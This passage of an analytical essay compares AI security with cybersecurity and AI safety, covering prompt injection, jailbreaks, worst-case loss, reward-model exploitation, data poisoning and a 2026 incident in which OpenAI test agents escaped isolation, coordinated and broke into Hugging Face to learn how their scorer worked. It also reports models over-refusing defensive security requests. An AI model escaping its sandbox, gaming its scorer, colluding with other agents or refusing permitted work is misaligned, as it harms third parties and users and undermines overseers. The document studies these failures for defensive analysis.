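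Established safeguards also help a great deal. The vendor could keep customers' details out of the chatbot's training data and let it look them up in a database that first checks who is asking. This is ordinary access control, and it would prevent the leak even if the model obeyed every attacker. Isolation, which means running the chatbot where it can't reach other systems, limits what an attacker gains by taking it over. Logs of questions and answers let the vendor find out afterwards whose details the chatbot exposed.

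Security teams already live with flaws they can't patch. Lohn and Hoffman mention Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in computer processors whose fixes came slowly and made computers slower. Companies also leave many fixable flaws alone because they can't keep up. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026), people reported an average of 174 flaws a day to the catalogue in the first part of 2026, up from 132 in 2025. At a forum that the CVE Program (2026) held in July, participants said that AI tools for finding flaws were adding to the load, and one speaker called perfect remediation unrealistic. Cybersecurity Dive's *CVE Program eyes automation and globalization to weather AI ‘vulnpocalypse’* quotes a CISA official who told security leaders to prepare to argue that "not patching something, ever, is an option". The comparison at the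 start of this section therefore makes ordinary software look slightly better than it is, because in practice many of its flaws never get to the last step.

The best precedent for securing a model may be how companies guard against an employee believing a stranger's email. They limit what each person can do alone, require a second person to approve large payments, and keep records. The same measures help with a model.

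The comparison between models and employees is limited, because an attacker can practise a deception many times on a widely used model but not on a particular employee. Employees also differ from each other, so a story that fools one may make the next suspicious, and they may warn their colleagues. Measures that limit the damage therefore carry over from people to models better than measures that rely on someone noticing the deception.

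The most careful statement of the view that cybersecurity should absorb these problems came out of a workshop that CSET and Stanford's Cyber Policy Center held in July 2022. The participants included security specialists from industry, machine learning researchers, lawyers and government officials. Musser and colleagues report that the participants agreed on many of the differences that Lohn and Hoffman had described, which is to be expected because Lohn helped organise the workshop. They added that it is often unclear what counts as a vulnerability. For example, a person wearing sunglasses may defeat a face recognition system, but this is hardly an attack if they only wanted to block the sun.

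Even so, the participants did not think these differences justified a separate set of processes. They recommended that researchers and companies experiment with extending the existing ones, including the catalogue of flaws, severity scores and private disclosure. They also warned companies against handing AI to their existing security teams without more training and resources. Some machine learning developers lack security knowledge too. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (Appel, 2025) cites an interview study in which 24% of developers had not heard of any of the common types of attack the researchers mentioned.

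This was the judgement of invited experts rather than a test result, and they made it before language-model agents were common. Later events partly support it, since the maintainers of the catalogues and scores have chosen to extend them, as the entry for prompt injection, the CVE guide and OWASP's method show. It is unclear whether the extended processes work well, because many vendors lack a reporting channel or exclude AI weaknesses.

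SC Media argues the opposite, that existing controls can't reach the places where AI systems fail. A prompt injection arrives in a legitimate session from a user with a valid login, so tools that look for unusual network traffic or stolen passwords have nothing to detect, and code scanners won't find it either. The article overstates the problem by treating it as a failure of every established discipline, because limits on what an agent can do work whether or not anyone detects the attack. But it makes a good point about permissions, which is that an agent decides how to use them as it works. An agent that needs to send email for its job, such as out-of-office replies, can use the same permission to send a resignation letter the user didn't ask for. Ordinary access control can remove a permission, but it can't ensure that the agent uses the remaining ones as the user intended.

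### Which practices carry over

Appel, summarising earlier research, writes that machine learning security has largely the same goals as traditional security but uses very different measures. The comparison of the two leaks suggests that only some of the measures differ.

| Cybersecurity practice | How well it works for learned models |
|---|---|
| Access control, isolation and logging | Carries over, because it limits or records the damage without relying on the model |
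| Finding and patching flaws in the surrounding code | Carries over unchanged |
| Private disclosure | Needs changing, so that reports include the model's version and settings and reach every affected developer |
| Identifiers | Need changing, so that they can cover a defect in one version of a model, such as memorised records |
| Severity scores | Need changing, so that they take account of success rates and repeated attempts |
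| Patch management | Needs changing, because a new model may be only partly repaired and may behave differently in other ways |
| Security testing | Needs changing, because one failed attack proves little and testers have to vary and repeat their attempts |
| Reading the code to find the cause of a flaw | Fails for the weights |
| Checking the version to confirm that a flaw is gone | Fails unless the fix was complete, as when the vendor removed the records and retrained |
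| Setting permissions on individual records | Fails for anything the model has memorised |

The practices that fail all require someone to locate the part of the system that causes the flaw or holds the data. Programmers can do this with code and databases, but nobody can yet do it reliably with the weights of a large model. Cybersecurity methods are therefore insufficient where a product depends on the model's judgement or where the model has memorised something secret. A larger number of practices only need changing, which supports the workshop's recommendation to extend the existing routine. Most of those changes require people who understand both software security and machine learning.

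## How AI security differs from AI safety

Advocates of a separate field also claim that AI safety work is not enough to protect against attackers. Whether they are right depends partly on how AI safety is defined. If it covers only accidents, the claim is true by definition. If it covers every kind of harm from AI systems, it already includes attacks, and advocates can only argue that safety researchers study them too little or with the wrong methods.

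### Accidents, attacks and what needs protecting

Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, distinguish the two by intent. They define AI safety as a system's ability to avoid causing unintended harm to people, environments or institutions, even when its inputs, goals or conditions of use are uncertain. They define AI security as its ability to withstand intentional attacks and preserve confidentiality, integrity and availability. On this view, a medical system that misreads an X-ray has a safety problem if the cause is a flaw in the image, and a security problem if the cause is that someone poisoned its training data.

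Their main illustration comes from computer networks. Suppose Alice sends Bob the number 417 over a noisy line that sometimes garbles a digit. She adds a checksum, a short value that anyone can work out from the message. A simple checksum is the last digit of the sum of the message's digits, so 417 gives 4 + 1 + 7 = 12 and a checksum of 2. If noise turns the 4 into a 9, Bob works out 9 + 1 + 7 = 17, gets 7 instead of 2, and knows something went wrong.

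Now suppose an adversary, Eve, controls the line and wants Bob to read 917. She changes the message and replaces the checksum with 7, so Bob notices nothing. To stop her, Alice needs a message authentication code, which depends on the message and a key that only she and Bob know. Without the key, Eve can't work out the code for 917. Lin and colleagues take this to show that accidents and attacks require different tools, even when the damage is the same.

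The example supports the advocates' claim up to a point. A checksum that deals well with noise still fails against Eve, and so would a more elaborate checksum without a key. But the authentication code also detects noise, so a tool designed against attackers can sometimes also do the safety job. The code works because cryptographers have secret keys and mathematical problems that are too hard to solve in practice. Developers of language models have nothing as dependable, so calling a weakness a security problem doesn't mean that security specialists can solve it.

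*AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) also separates accidents from attacks, but it adds a distinction based on what needs protecting. It describes safety as protecting the outside world from the system, and security as protecting the system from malicious outsiders. Safety failures include a self-driving car hitting a pedestrian and a chatbot misleading its users. Security includes keeping the training data secret and preventing outsiders from manipulating the model's answers.

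The two criteria give different results when an attack on a system harms the world. If someone hacks a self-driving car and makes it hit a pedestrian, the whole incident belongs to security under the intent criterion, because the hacker caused it deliberately. But the break-in is a security failure and the pedestrian's injury is a safety failure if we classify by what needs protecting. Lin and colleagues themselves call such a crash a safety failure, although the hacker intended it. Their definition doesn't specify whose intentions count. If it means the manufacturer's, nearly all harm from attacks is unintended and therefore falls under safety.

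Some accidents damage only the system, as when a technician overwrites part of the training data by mistake. If safety and security are distinguished by intent, this is not a security failure, because nobody attacked anything. If they are distinguished by what needs protecting, it is not a safety failure, at least until the model harms someone, nor a security failure, because there is no malicious outsider. Sources also disagree about misuse. CSET assigns it to safety, while *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (2025), from NVIDIA, assigns it to security.

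Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, doubt that sorting requirements this way helps. In their example, a company requires approval for refunds above $50. An agent might break this rule because an attacker tricked it or because it made a mistake, so the same rule can be a security requirement or a safety requirement. The team also reviewed 80 benchmarks for the security and safety of agents. In 61%, the agent received no security or safety requirements, and in another 24% it received only vague goals, such as refusing anything "unsafe" without a definition of the word. Engineers can't check whether an agent meets an unwritten requirement, whether it concerns security or safety.

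### Average loss and worst loss

Researchers who prepare for accidents often try to minimise a different quantity from those who prepare for attackers. As before, let w stand for a model's weights and x for an input. L(w, x) is the loss, meaning the harm that results when a model with weights w receives the input x. Some inputs are more common than others, and p(x) is the share of ordinary inputs that are x. Safety work often looks for the weights that minimise

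average loss = Σ p(x) · L(w, x), added up over all inputs x

An adversary does not choose inputs at their ordinary rates. Let A be the set of inputs that the adversary can send, which depends on the threat model. Security work looks for the weights that minimise

worst loss = max L(w, x), the largest loss for any input x in A

The formula for the worst loss doesn't include p(x), the frequency of input x, because the adversary can send a rare input as often as they like.

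Suppose a company's AI agent answers customers and can pay refunds, but a few odd combinations of words make it refund $10,000 to someone who is owed nothing. One ordinary query in a million contains such a combination, so the average loss is one cent per query, which the company might well accept. But an attacker who discovers one of the combinations can trigger the failure every time, so a hundred queries would cost the company a million dollars instead of the usual average of one dollar.

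The company could retrain the agent on the queries where it failed. If this prevents 99% of the failures in ordinary use, the average loss falls to a hundredth of a cent. The worst loss remains $10,000, because the attacker needs only one combination that still works.

Alternatively, the company could use ordinary code to block refunds above $50 until an employee approves them. If the employees reject every wrongful claim, the worst loss falls to $50. But if one honest customer in a hundred now has to wait, and each delay costs the company $5 in lost business, the average loss rises to about five cents.

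| Measure | Average loss per ordinary query | Worst loss per query |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0.01 | $10,000 |
| Retraining on past failures | $0.0001 | $10,000 |
| Approval for refunds above $50 | about $0.05 | $50 |

Retraining succeeds when measured by the average and fails when measured by the worst case, while the approval rule does the opposite. The company would need more than these two numbers to choose between the defenses. The worst-case loss doesn't reflect that an attacker might need weeks to find a combination that still works after retraining. An attacker could also claim $50 a thousand times, so the approval rule would need a limit on total refunds.

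Watermarks for AI-generated text perform well by only one standard. A developer can hide a statistical pattern in a model's output so that software can recognise the text as machine-written. This is useful when people aren't trying to hide where the text came from. But Qi and colleagues point out that every watermarked text has an equivalent without the watermark, and that an attacker who knows enough about the system could produce it. They think policymakers sometimes pass rules that suit honest users and expect those rules to solve the security problem too.

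Training a model to refuse harmful requests can have the same weakness. In FAR.AI's tests, for example, DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused plainly worded harmful requests but was vulnerable to jailbreaks. Qi and colleagues explain that this can happen because developers train the model to refuse many examples of forbidden requests, which minimises the average loss on those examples. An attacker will then look for a request unlike any of them.

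Improving an agent's average behavior is still useful. Hong and colleagues found that replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5 reduced the share of runs in which an agent broke its rules from 52% to 20% on one benchmark. But they argue that a company whose agent could leak a patient database needs to know whether it can rule out certain actions, even when an adversary is trying to cause them.

Safety researchers study rare events with severe consequences as well as average performance. Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021) give these events a lot of attention in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*. For example, a self-driving car has to recognise a stop sign that is tilted or partly hidden, but ignore one printed on a shirt. Nobody arranges such events to exploit the car's weaknesses, so solving one problem doesn't prompt a new one, whereas an adversary will respond to a defence by trying something else.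 Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that the same research might still help with both, because a system that withstands the worst an adversary can do may also cope better with unusual accidents.

The evidence for this is mixed. Adversarial training, which Qi and colleagues call a classic security technique, combines the two formulas. The developer finds the small change to each ordinary image that increases the loss most, then minimises the average of these worst losses. Qi and colleagues cite research in which this made classifiers harder to fool but less accurate on ordinary images, and evidence that resistance to adversaries can reduce resistance to natural changes. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from FAR.AI, calls the loss of accuracy a "robustness tax". In 2022, the method with the best guaranteed resistance to small changes classified 84%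 of unaltered images correctly, an accuracy that ordinary classifiers had reached four years earlier. Because of these losses, a team worried mainly about accidents could reasonably reject adversarial training even where a security team would insist on it.

### Which field contains the other

Researchers also disagree about whether one field is part of the other. A 2021 paper by Hendrycks and colleagues places security problems within safety. It divides machine learning safety research into robustness, monitoring, alignment (building models that pursue human values) and "systemic safety", which concerns how people handle the models. Robustness includes adversarial examples, monitoring includes backdoors and malicious use, and systemic safety includes cyberattacks. At least some safety researchers were therefore already treating attacks as part of their subject. Nicholas Carlini, the security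 researcher who repeatedly broke other people's defences for image models, co-wrote the paper.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) also uses "safety" broadly. It divides risks into malicious use, including cyberattacks and help with biological weapons; malfunctions; and systemic risks, such as effects on jobs. According to Lin and colleagues, the 2025 edition defined safety to include preventing AI from "being used for nefarious purposes", and defined security separately as resilience to technical interference, such as cyberattacks or leaks of a model's source code. The broad use of "safety" therefore covers attacks that people carry out with AI more clearly than attacks on AI systems.

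Thacker does the opposite and uses AI security as the umbrella term. He treats safety as the narrower task of preventing AI from saying harmful things, such as racist remarks or instructions for making bombs. Another part of AI security, which he calls "AI model security", is protecting models from theft and poisoned data. He gives no theoretical reason why security should be the wider term.

*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) separates alignment, system safety and security. Khlaaf argues that AI researchers often confuse a system that does what people want with a safe one. For example, a self-driving car should move into the correct lane before a turn. Like alignment, this requirement concerns what the system is meant to do. A safety requirement limits the harm the car may do in the process, for instance by forbidding it to cross into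 another lane if this would force another driver to brake or swerve sharply. A car could meet the first requirement perfectly and still be dangerous, so Khlaaf would not count alignment as part of safety.

Much like Qi and colleagues, she defines safety as preventing the system from harming its surroundings and security as preventing the surroundings from harming the system. She concludes that threat models are poorly suited to finding the harm a system might cause when nobody attacks it. In her view, companies that use the security term "red teaming" for probing a chatbot for harmful answers are usually testing its safety rather than its readiness for an attack.

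Although Khlaaf separates the aims, she thinks a safety assessment can often include a threat model. Safety engineers list hazards, which are conditions that could lead to harm, and rate each by its probability and severity. A threat can be one of these hazards. But multiplying probability by severity gives an average, like the average loss above. Qi and colleagues argue that past data are a poor guide to the probability of an attack, because attackers keep changing their methods. In the refund example, the probability jumps from one in a million to nearly one as soon as an attacker learns the right words. An assessment that treats attacks as hazards has to allow for such changes in probability.

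Companies that sell AI products and security tools tend to favour a combined scheme. *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025) defines security as ensuring accountability and protecting AI systems from unauthorised use, attacks on availability and loss of integrity. It defines safety as helping to ensure that AI systems behave ethically, reliably, fairly, transparently and in line with human values. Accountability is unusual in a definition of security, and the report includes it because people now give agents their own permissions and so need to be able to check and control what the agents do. Many safety researchers would regard that as their own subject. The report lists 19 possible attacker goals and 25 categories of harmful content, and argues that attackers often combine the two, for example by getting past a content filter while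 stealing data.

| Source | What safety covers | What security covers |
|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | Unintended harm | Intentional attacks |
| Qi and colleagues | Harm the system does to the world | Harm malicious outsiders do to the system |
| CSET | Harm from misuse or malfunction | Malicious actors who subvert a system or steal the model or its data |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Accidents, misuse and attacks | Problems within safety |
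| Thacker | Harmful statements by AI, as a part of security | Everything, including alignment |
| Khlaaf | Harm the system does to its surroundings, even when it works as intended | Harm the surroundings do to the system |
| Chang and colleagues | Ethical, reliable behaviour in line with human values | Attacks on AI systems, and accountability |

*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey, adopts the definitions of Lin and colleagues but groups problems by the defences they share. It puts security with privacy because encryption, access rules and monitoring help with both, and safety with robustness because constraints on what an agent may do help with both.

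Treating attacks as a safety problem makes safety researchers responsible for defending against them but doesn't provide a solution. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledged in 2021 that defences were struggling to keep pace with attacks. The claim that safety work is not enough is therefore more convincing as a criticism of particular methods, such as training on a fixed list of forbidden requests, than of what the field studies.

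### Funding, reports and translation

Qi and colleagues argue that the split between safety and security has practical effects, including on research funding. The US National Science Foundation's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme explicitly excluded "research on securing learning-enabled systems against adversaries". DARPA, the US defence research agency, funded that kind of work through a separate programme, Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception. The government therefore funded both kinds of research, but a project that studied accidents and attacks together would have been harder to fit into this arrangement.

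Medical device regulation is better evidence that safety rules can overlook attackers. American manufacturers already had to follow a framework for managing safety risks, but the Food and Drug Administration still had to issue guidance in 2014 to make sure they considered cybersecurity, and a 2022 law made this a requirement. This suggests that regulators should name security explicitly. It doesn't show that security needs separate researchers, since the same manufacturer has to deal with both kinds of risk.

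Qi and colleagues looked at AI developers' technical reports on large language models. In the paper on Llama 2, Meta's 2023 model, the word "safety" appears 299 times and "security" only five times, never in connection with AI security. Word counts are weak evidence, because a paper can discuss attacks under the heading of safety. But Qi and colleagues say that such reports seldom systematically examined how well the models withstood adversaries.

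The criticism no longer fits some of the leading companies. The 2026 reports on Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, discussed earlier, both give attack success rates, including some unflattering ones. But these results concern prompt injection, so they don't show how carefully the companies look for poisoned training data. They also come from two of the richest developers, and others may publish much less.

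Conversely, Qi and colleagues warn that people who think only about determined adversaries may reject simple measures that such adversaries can get around, even if those measures would prevent many accidents. They cite research in which a defence that attackers had already broken still made image classifiers more resistant to ordinary distortions.

The distinction may also matter in court. In the United States, a company that released a model without any safeguards could be liable for harm the model caused. But if the company had followed good practice and a user deliberately got around its safeguards, a court might find the company not liable. Qi and colleagues add that such cases are difficult to judge because the industry has no settled standard for protecting models from attack.

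Chinese and Russian each use one word for both safety and security (*anquan* and *bezopasnost*), which caused difficulties in talks about nuclear weapons. Negotiators had to specify which they meant because the United States was often more willing to share safety techniques than security techniques, which could have revealed weaknesses in its own systems. Qi and colleagues fear similar confusion over AI. If American negotiators proposed an agreement on "AI safety" that included security, other countries might be surprised by its scope, since negotiators in other fields have traditionally kept the two apart. Qi and colleagues base this prediction on the nuclear case and don't report a failed negotiation about AI.

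### When alignment methods need to withstand attack

Safety researchers may need security methods even without a human attacker, because they often use one model to train or check another. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common alignment method, people compare a model's answers, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers people prefer. They then train the main model to get high scores from the reward model.

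*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* argues that this puts the two models in an adversarial relationship. Training reinforces whatever scores well, including answers that the reward model scores too highly. Suppose the reward model scores 999 of 1,000 possible answers correctly but gives its highest score to the remaining one, which is nonsense. It is 99.9% accurate, but training that searches for the highest score will tend to find the nonsense. The attacker in the refund example found the rare failure in much the same way.

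The essay gives evidence that this happens. Reward models for language have given high scores to gibberish, so developers add a penalty that keeps the main model close to its original behaviour. In one experiment, a robot learned to fool human judges by appearing to grasp an object. The attack on the Go program KataGo, described earlier, suggests that the exploiting system doesn't need to be very capable. The attacking program began to win decisively after as little as 0.3% of KataGo's training time, or 6% against a version that KataGo's developers had strengthened.

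The severity of the problem depends on the alignment method. FAR.AI rates the risk as high when a helper model directly provides the score that the main model is trained to increase. This includes proposals in which AI systems help people judge work too difficult for people to check alone. The risk is lower when the main model learns by imitating human examples, because this training does little to reward deception. It is also lower for a tool that only inspects a finished model. But developers are unlikely to discard an expensive model after one failed inspection. If they adjust its training and inspect it again, the model may pass because the tool misses its remaining faults.

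These ratings are subjective, and so are the essay's forecasts. It gives a 20% chance that researchers will solve the problem of adversarial attacks before AI is powerful enough to transform society, a 45% chance that they will solve it afterwards, and a 35% chance that they never will. "Solve" here means only that nobody could practically exploit such a system to cause a catastrophe. The forecasts date from March 2023 and come from an organisation that works on this problem, so they are better read as a statement of its concerns than as reliable probabilities.

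Alignment methods may be able to cope with some exploitable helper models. People can correct a reward model during training if they notice in time that the main model is exploiting it. A tool that examines the main model's weights is harder to fool than one that reads its answers, because the model has no direct control over its weights. FAR.AI is most enthusiastic about "fault-tolerant" alignment, meaning methods that would work even if the helper models remained vulnerable. It prefers this approach because many researchers have already tried to make models resistant to attack and made only modest progress.

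Under definitions of security that require an outside attacker, this problem belongs to safety. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026), for example, limits security to malicious actors "other than the model itself", so a main model that fools its reward model would be a safety problem. But a safety researcher who measured only the reward model's average accuracy would miss it. They would have to search for the answers the reward model overrates most, as a security tester would. Similarly, the only way to find out whether fault-tolerant methods tolerate an exploited helper is to exploit one. Safety work therefore needs adversarial testing for some of its own purposes. This supports the advocates' claim about methods, but it makes it harder to hand all such testing to a separate field.

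## Cases that the definitions do not settle

Sorting failures by intent, or by whether the harm falls on the world or on the system, works well for a misread X-ray. Both criteria help less when nobody is harmed, nobody attacks the system, or the attacker isn't a person. In the five cases below, the practical questions are who should work on the problem and how they would know they had succeeded.

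### A jailbreak that produces nothing dangerous

Suppose a user gets a chatbot to explain how to build a bomb, but the answer is vague, partly wrong and no better than a web search. Qi and colleagues report that critics of jailbreak research often cite this example. The critics argue that such answers are too naive and impractical to be a hazard, and that a jailbreak is not a problem if it does no harm.

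Qi and colleagues reply that the guardrail, the mechanism meant to make the model refuse, is a critical property of the system. An attacker who breaks it has caused a security failure, whatever the model then writes. They call the attacks and defences around guardrails a "self-contained security game", which researchers can study without first settling how much harm today's models could do. The results will be ready when models can do more.

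Both criteria assign this case to security, because the user got around the restriction on purpose and part of the system broke. The dispute is about whether the failure matters.

The critics are right that researchers count successes poorly. A test that counts every forbidden answer as a success gives a useless recipe the same weight as a working one. The guardrail argument can also be too broad. If breaking any restriction is a security failure, then it is a security failure when a passenger gets an airline's chatbot to write a poem that it isn't supposed to write.

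A jailbreak that extracts a useless recipe may also extract a useful one, since some of the jailbreaks that FAR.AI tested worked on most of the harmful requests in a field. One harmless answer is therefore weak evidence that the next will be harmless. Security researchers should study such jailbreaks, using the attack success rate to measure how well the guardrail works. To decide how much the guardrail is worth, they also need to know how much more the answers would help someone than a library would.

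### A paying customer with a criminal purpose

A fraudster subscribes to a chatbot and asks it for a polite letter in which a landlord gives his tenants new bank details. The model writes it, as it would for a real landlord. The fraudster did not plant any text or get around a refusal, and the model works as its developer intended.

The intent criterion does not classify the landlord's letter. Someone intended the harm, so it isn't a safety problem as Lin and colleagues define safety, but nobody attacked the system, so it isn't a security problem either. Lin and colleagues count some misuse as a safety problem and some as a security problem. Their safety example is a user who relies on false medical advice that the model gave because of gaps in its training data. Their security example is an attacker who uses prompt injection to get malicious code. The letter involves neither a shortcoming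 of the model nor an exploit. Sorting problems by what needs protecting makes the letter a safety problem, because the tenants lose their money.

Safety researchers could train the model to refuse more often, but the text of a request rarely reveals its purpose. Scale Labs' *Defensive Refusal Bias* describes a test with 2,390 examples from an American competition in which students defend computer networks. Models refused requests containing security-related keywords 2.72 times as often as neutral requests with the same meaning. They refused 43.8% of requests to help make a system harder to attack, and they refused more often when users said they had permission.

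Even an accurate filter can block more honest requests than criminal ones if few requests are criminal. Suppose 100 of a million requests are criminal, and the filter blocks 90% of those and 1% of the honest ones. It then blocks 90 criminal requests and about 10,000 honest ones. A developer who reports only the blocked criminal requests leaves out most of the requests the filter blocks.

In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, Saxe (2026) prefers monitoring, abuse detection and rapid response to restricting what models will do. A developer can learn more from seeing an account request 5,000 landlord letters in a week than from reading any single letter. This approach only works where the developer runs the model, and Saxe says that models anyone can download are just a few months behind.

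In AI as Normal Technology's *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan conclude that neither training a model to behave nor containing it helps against malicious users, so society needs defences where the harm would occur. In the case of the landlord's letter, a bank might delay first payments to a new account. In the same publication's *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?*, they object to treating problems such as AI's contribution to biological risk as "AI safety" problems for alignment to solve. The fraud case supports their objection, because abuse teams and banks are best placed to help, and success is measured by how much fraud they prevent and how many honest customers they turn away.

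### A curious user

In 2016 Microsoft put a chatbot called Tay on Twitter, and users soon got it to post offensive messages. Qi and colleagues mention Tay as an example of a grey area, because casual users sometimes give a system hostile inputs out of curiosity or for amusement. Some of Tay's users may well have been malicious, but others may only have wanted to see what would happen.

Suppose a user provoked Tay into posting offensive messages but meant no harm. The user attacked Tay if an attack only requires intending to break a restriction, but this was an accident if an attack requires intending harm. Classifying the case by what needs protecting also gives two answers, because the posts offended the public and the guardrail failed. In a private chat that nobody else reads, the output doesn't offend the public, so the guardrail failure is the only problem.

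Some users provoke failures out of curiosity. Developers can mostly ignore that motive, which they can't observe anyway. Curious people are ordinary users, so the failures they provoke belong in the average loss. But they can also raise that average. A phrase that one user in a million would type becomes common once somebody posts it with a screenshot, and people with worse motives can copy it. The team that studies ordinary conversations is likely to see such a phrase first and should pass it to the people who search for worst cases. Together they could measure how often ordinary conversations go wrong and how quickly the developer blocks a trick after it becomes public.

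### False data by accident or by design

A hospital trains a model on ten million X-rays. In 250 of them, an old machine stamped a small mark in the corner. All 250 show a tumour but are labelled "healthy". The labels could be wrong because a clerk misread the old machine's codes or because an attacker changed them. The training set is identical in both cases, so the same training procedure produces the same model, which may learn to call any marked scan healthy.

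If intent separates safety from security, the clerk caused a safety problem and the attacker a security problem, although no test of the model could distinguish the two cases. If the distinction depends on what needs protecting, the missed tumours are a safety failure in both cases, and the attacker has also violated the integrity of the data. In both cases, the hospital has to correct 250 labels and train the model again.

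The cases differ in what the hospital should have done earlier and what it should expect next. If careless typing had made 1% of all labels wrong, checking 300 at random would find at least one error about 95% of the time (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). The same check would find any of the 250 false labels less than 1% of the time. Errors that rare usually do little damage because they are scattered among millions of correct labels. These are dangerous because they all train the model on the same false pattern, which a clerk would create by bad luck and an attacker would create deliberately. Afterwards, the clerk can learn the codes, but the attacker may try another hospital or another mark.

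Data specialists can measure protection against accidents by the share of wrong labels, but protecting against attackers requires searching for small groups of records that could teach the model a false rule. A hospital whose model misses tumours will probably notice the misses before it knows whether an accident or an attack caused them. If the hospital sends accidents to one team and attacks to another, somebody has to investigate the cause before the case can be assigned.

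### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI was running the agents to test how well its models could exploit software flaws, and no hacker had taken them over.

OpenAI gives its own account in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI agents, gives an outside account in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR sent Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra to OpenAI's offices for six days, together with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

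OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on a benchmark called ExploitGym and intended each to work alone, without internet access. According to METR, about 1,200 of them began to communicate on an improvised message board, where they left more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 later took part in the attack on Hugging Face, which peaked on 11 July. Of the 533 agents already active on the board when the attack began, more than 90% joined. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is also a public product.

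The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took credentials and obtained what OpenAI calls limited private data. Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breach reignites open-weights debate, raises liability questions* (2026) reports that the data included parts of three datasets of solutions to a related benchmark. Agents also gained control of a research cluster at OpenAI. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion before OpenAI contacted it. Hugging Face's team had trouble investigating because leading Western models refused to help reconstruct the attack and could not tell the company's staff from an attacker. The team ran a Chinese model on its own computers instead.

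METR inferred the agents' motive from the reasoning they wrote out as they worked. Many of the agents had impossible tasks. ExploitGym's makers estimate that 30% to 40% of its targets are impossible. The agents soon worked out how to produce the answers without solving the tasks, but they assumed in their reasoning that the program scoring them would also check how they had got each answer. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. METR used software to classify 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. The software classified 97 as interested in the scorer, and about 60 as having this as their main motive.

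OpenAI puts more weight on the search for solutions but agrees that reasoning about the scorer led the agents to continue. In fact, OpenAI's version of the test never checked how an agent reached its answer, and the attack did not improve the agents' scores.

METR found that agents often noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task and unethical, then joined anyway. Earlier reports had made the agents sound more innocent. Fortune (2026) wrote in July that the models may not have regarded what they were doing as cheating, which is hard to reconcile with METR's evidence. It also quoted Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, who said the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

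METR's findings on motive are less certain than its counts. The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to analyse them. They say they could not rule out that it misled them, and they had no time to check the 100 classifications in detail. METR took no payment from OpenAI, but it accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of the model, and OpenAI could remove confidential material from the report.

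### A failure of alignment or of security

In October 2026, Booth reported in TIME that the AI safety and cybersecurity communities were clashing over how to keep AI under control and who gets to decide whether it is safe (*AI Safety and Cybersecurity Should Be Allies. Instead, They're at Odds*). They interpreted the Hugging Face incident very differently.

Security practitioners mostly attribute the Hugging Face incident to carelessness. Horatau (2026), a security engineer, argues in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story* that it was a major operational failure and not a finding about what AI can do. Engineers who build sandboxes (closed environments for untrusted programs) have long assumed that something will eventually get out, so they add further barriers and monitoring to limit the damage. In Horatau's view, OpenAI ignored this even though it was testing models trained to find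 and exploit flaws. Sancho (2026), a threat researcher at the security company TrendAI, argues in *The Next AI Safety Challenge Isn't Intelligence, it's Authority* that the main question is what an agent can reach and with what permissions. Sancho cites Salvatore Stolfo's observation that none of the models "went rogue", because they pursued the goals they had been given.

Good evidence supports this reading. CyberScoop (2026) reports that an OpenAI team saw agents exchanging messages and using the internet in May, and that a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on 27 June, but OpenAI let the run continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) likewise describes several signs that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI says its current system for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the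 breach. The company had not been running such monitors on these tests.

Safety researchers ask why the agents tried to break out. One of the three investigators, in a personal essay on the blog Planned Obsolescence, calls the incident a major warning shot that might be the last. dpa-AFX's *AI Safety Debate Intensifies After OpenAI Model Breached Hugging Face Systems* (2026) describes people who want developers to train models not to pursue unintended goals, because more capable models may keep finding ways around technical barriers.

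The reports also support this reading. OpenAI found that training had reinforced attempts to probe the test environment, which became more common during a training run that contributed to the internal model. Agents also took goals from each other. One hesitated to run unauthorised code at Hugging Face, then went ahead when another agent posted "GO". Others refused, and one wrote that the attack was "clearly unethical".

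Part of the dispute is about influence. In *Secure What Is Already Here*, Lee (2026) complained in September that Geoffrey Hinton, Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra had briefed American senators on the dangers of AI with nobody from cybersecurity, forensics or incident response present.

OpenAI's own description of the incident changed. OpenAI (2026) published its first statement on 21 July under the heading "Security". In September, in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, the company wrote that it had first understood the event mainly as a security issue and later concluded that misaligned strategies had driven it. The plan of action in OpenAI's technical report has separate parts for infrastructure security, monitoring, alignment and incident response. A company may have its own reasons to emphasise the model's behaviour. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity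 stunt or Mea Culpa?*, media researcher Johannes Klingebiel says that talk of AI "going rogue" moves the blame from the company to the model.

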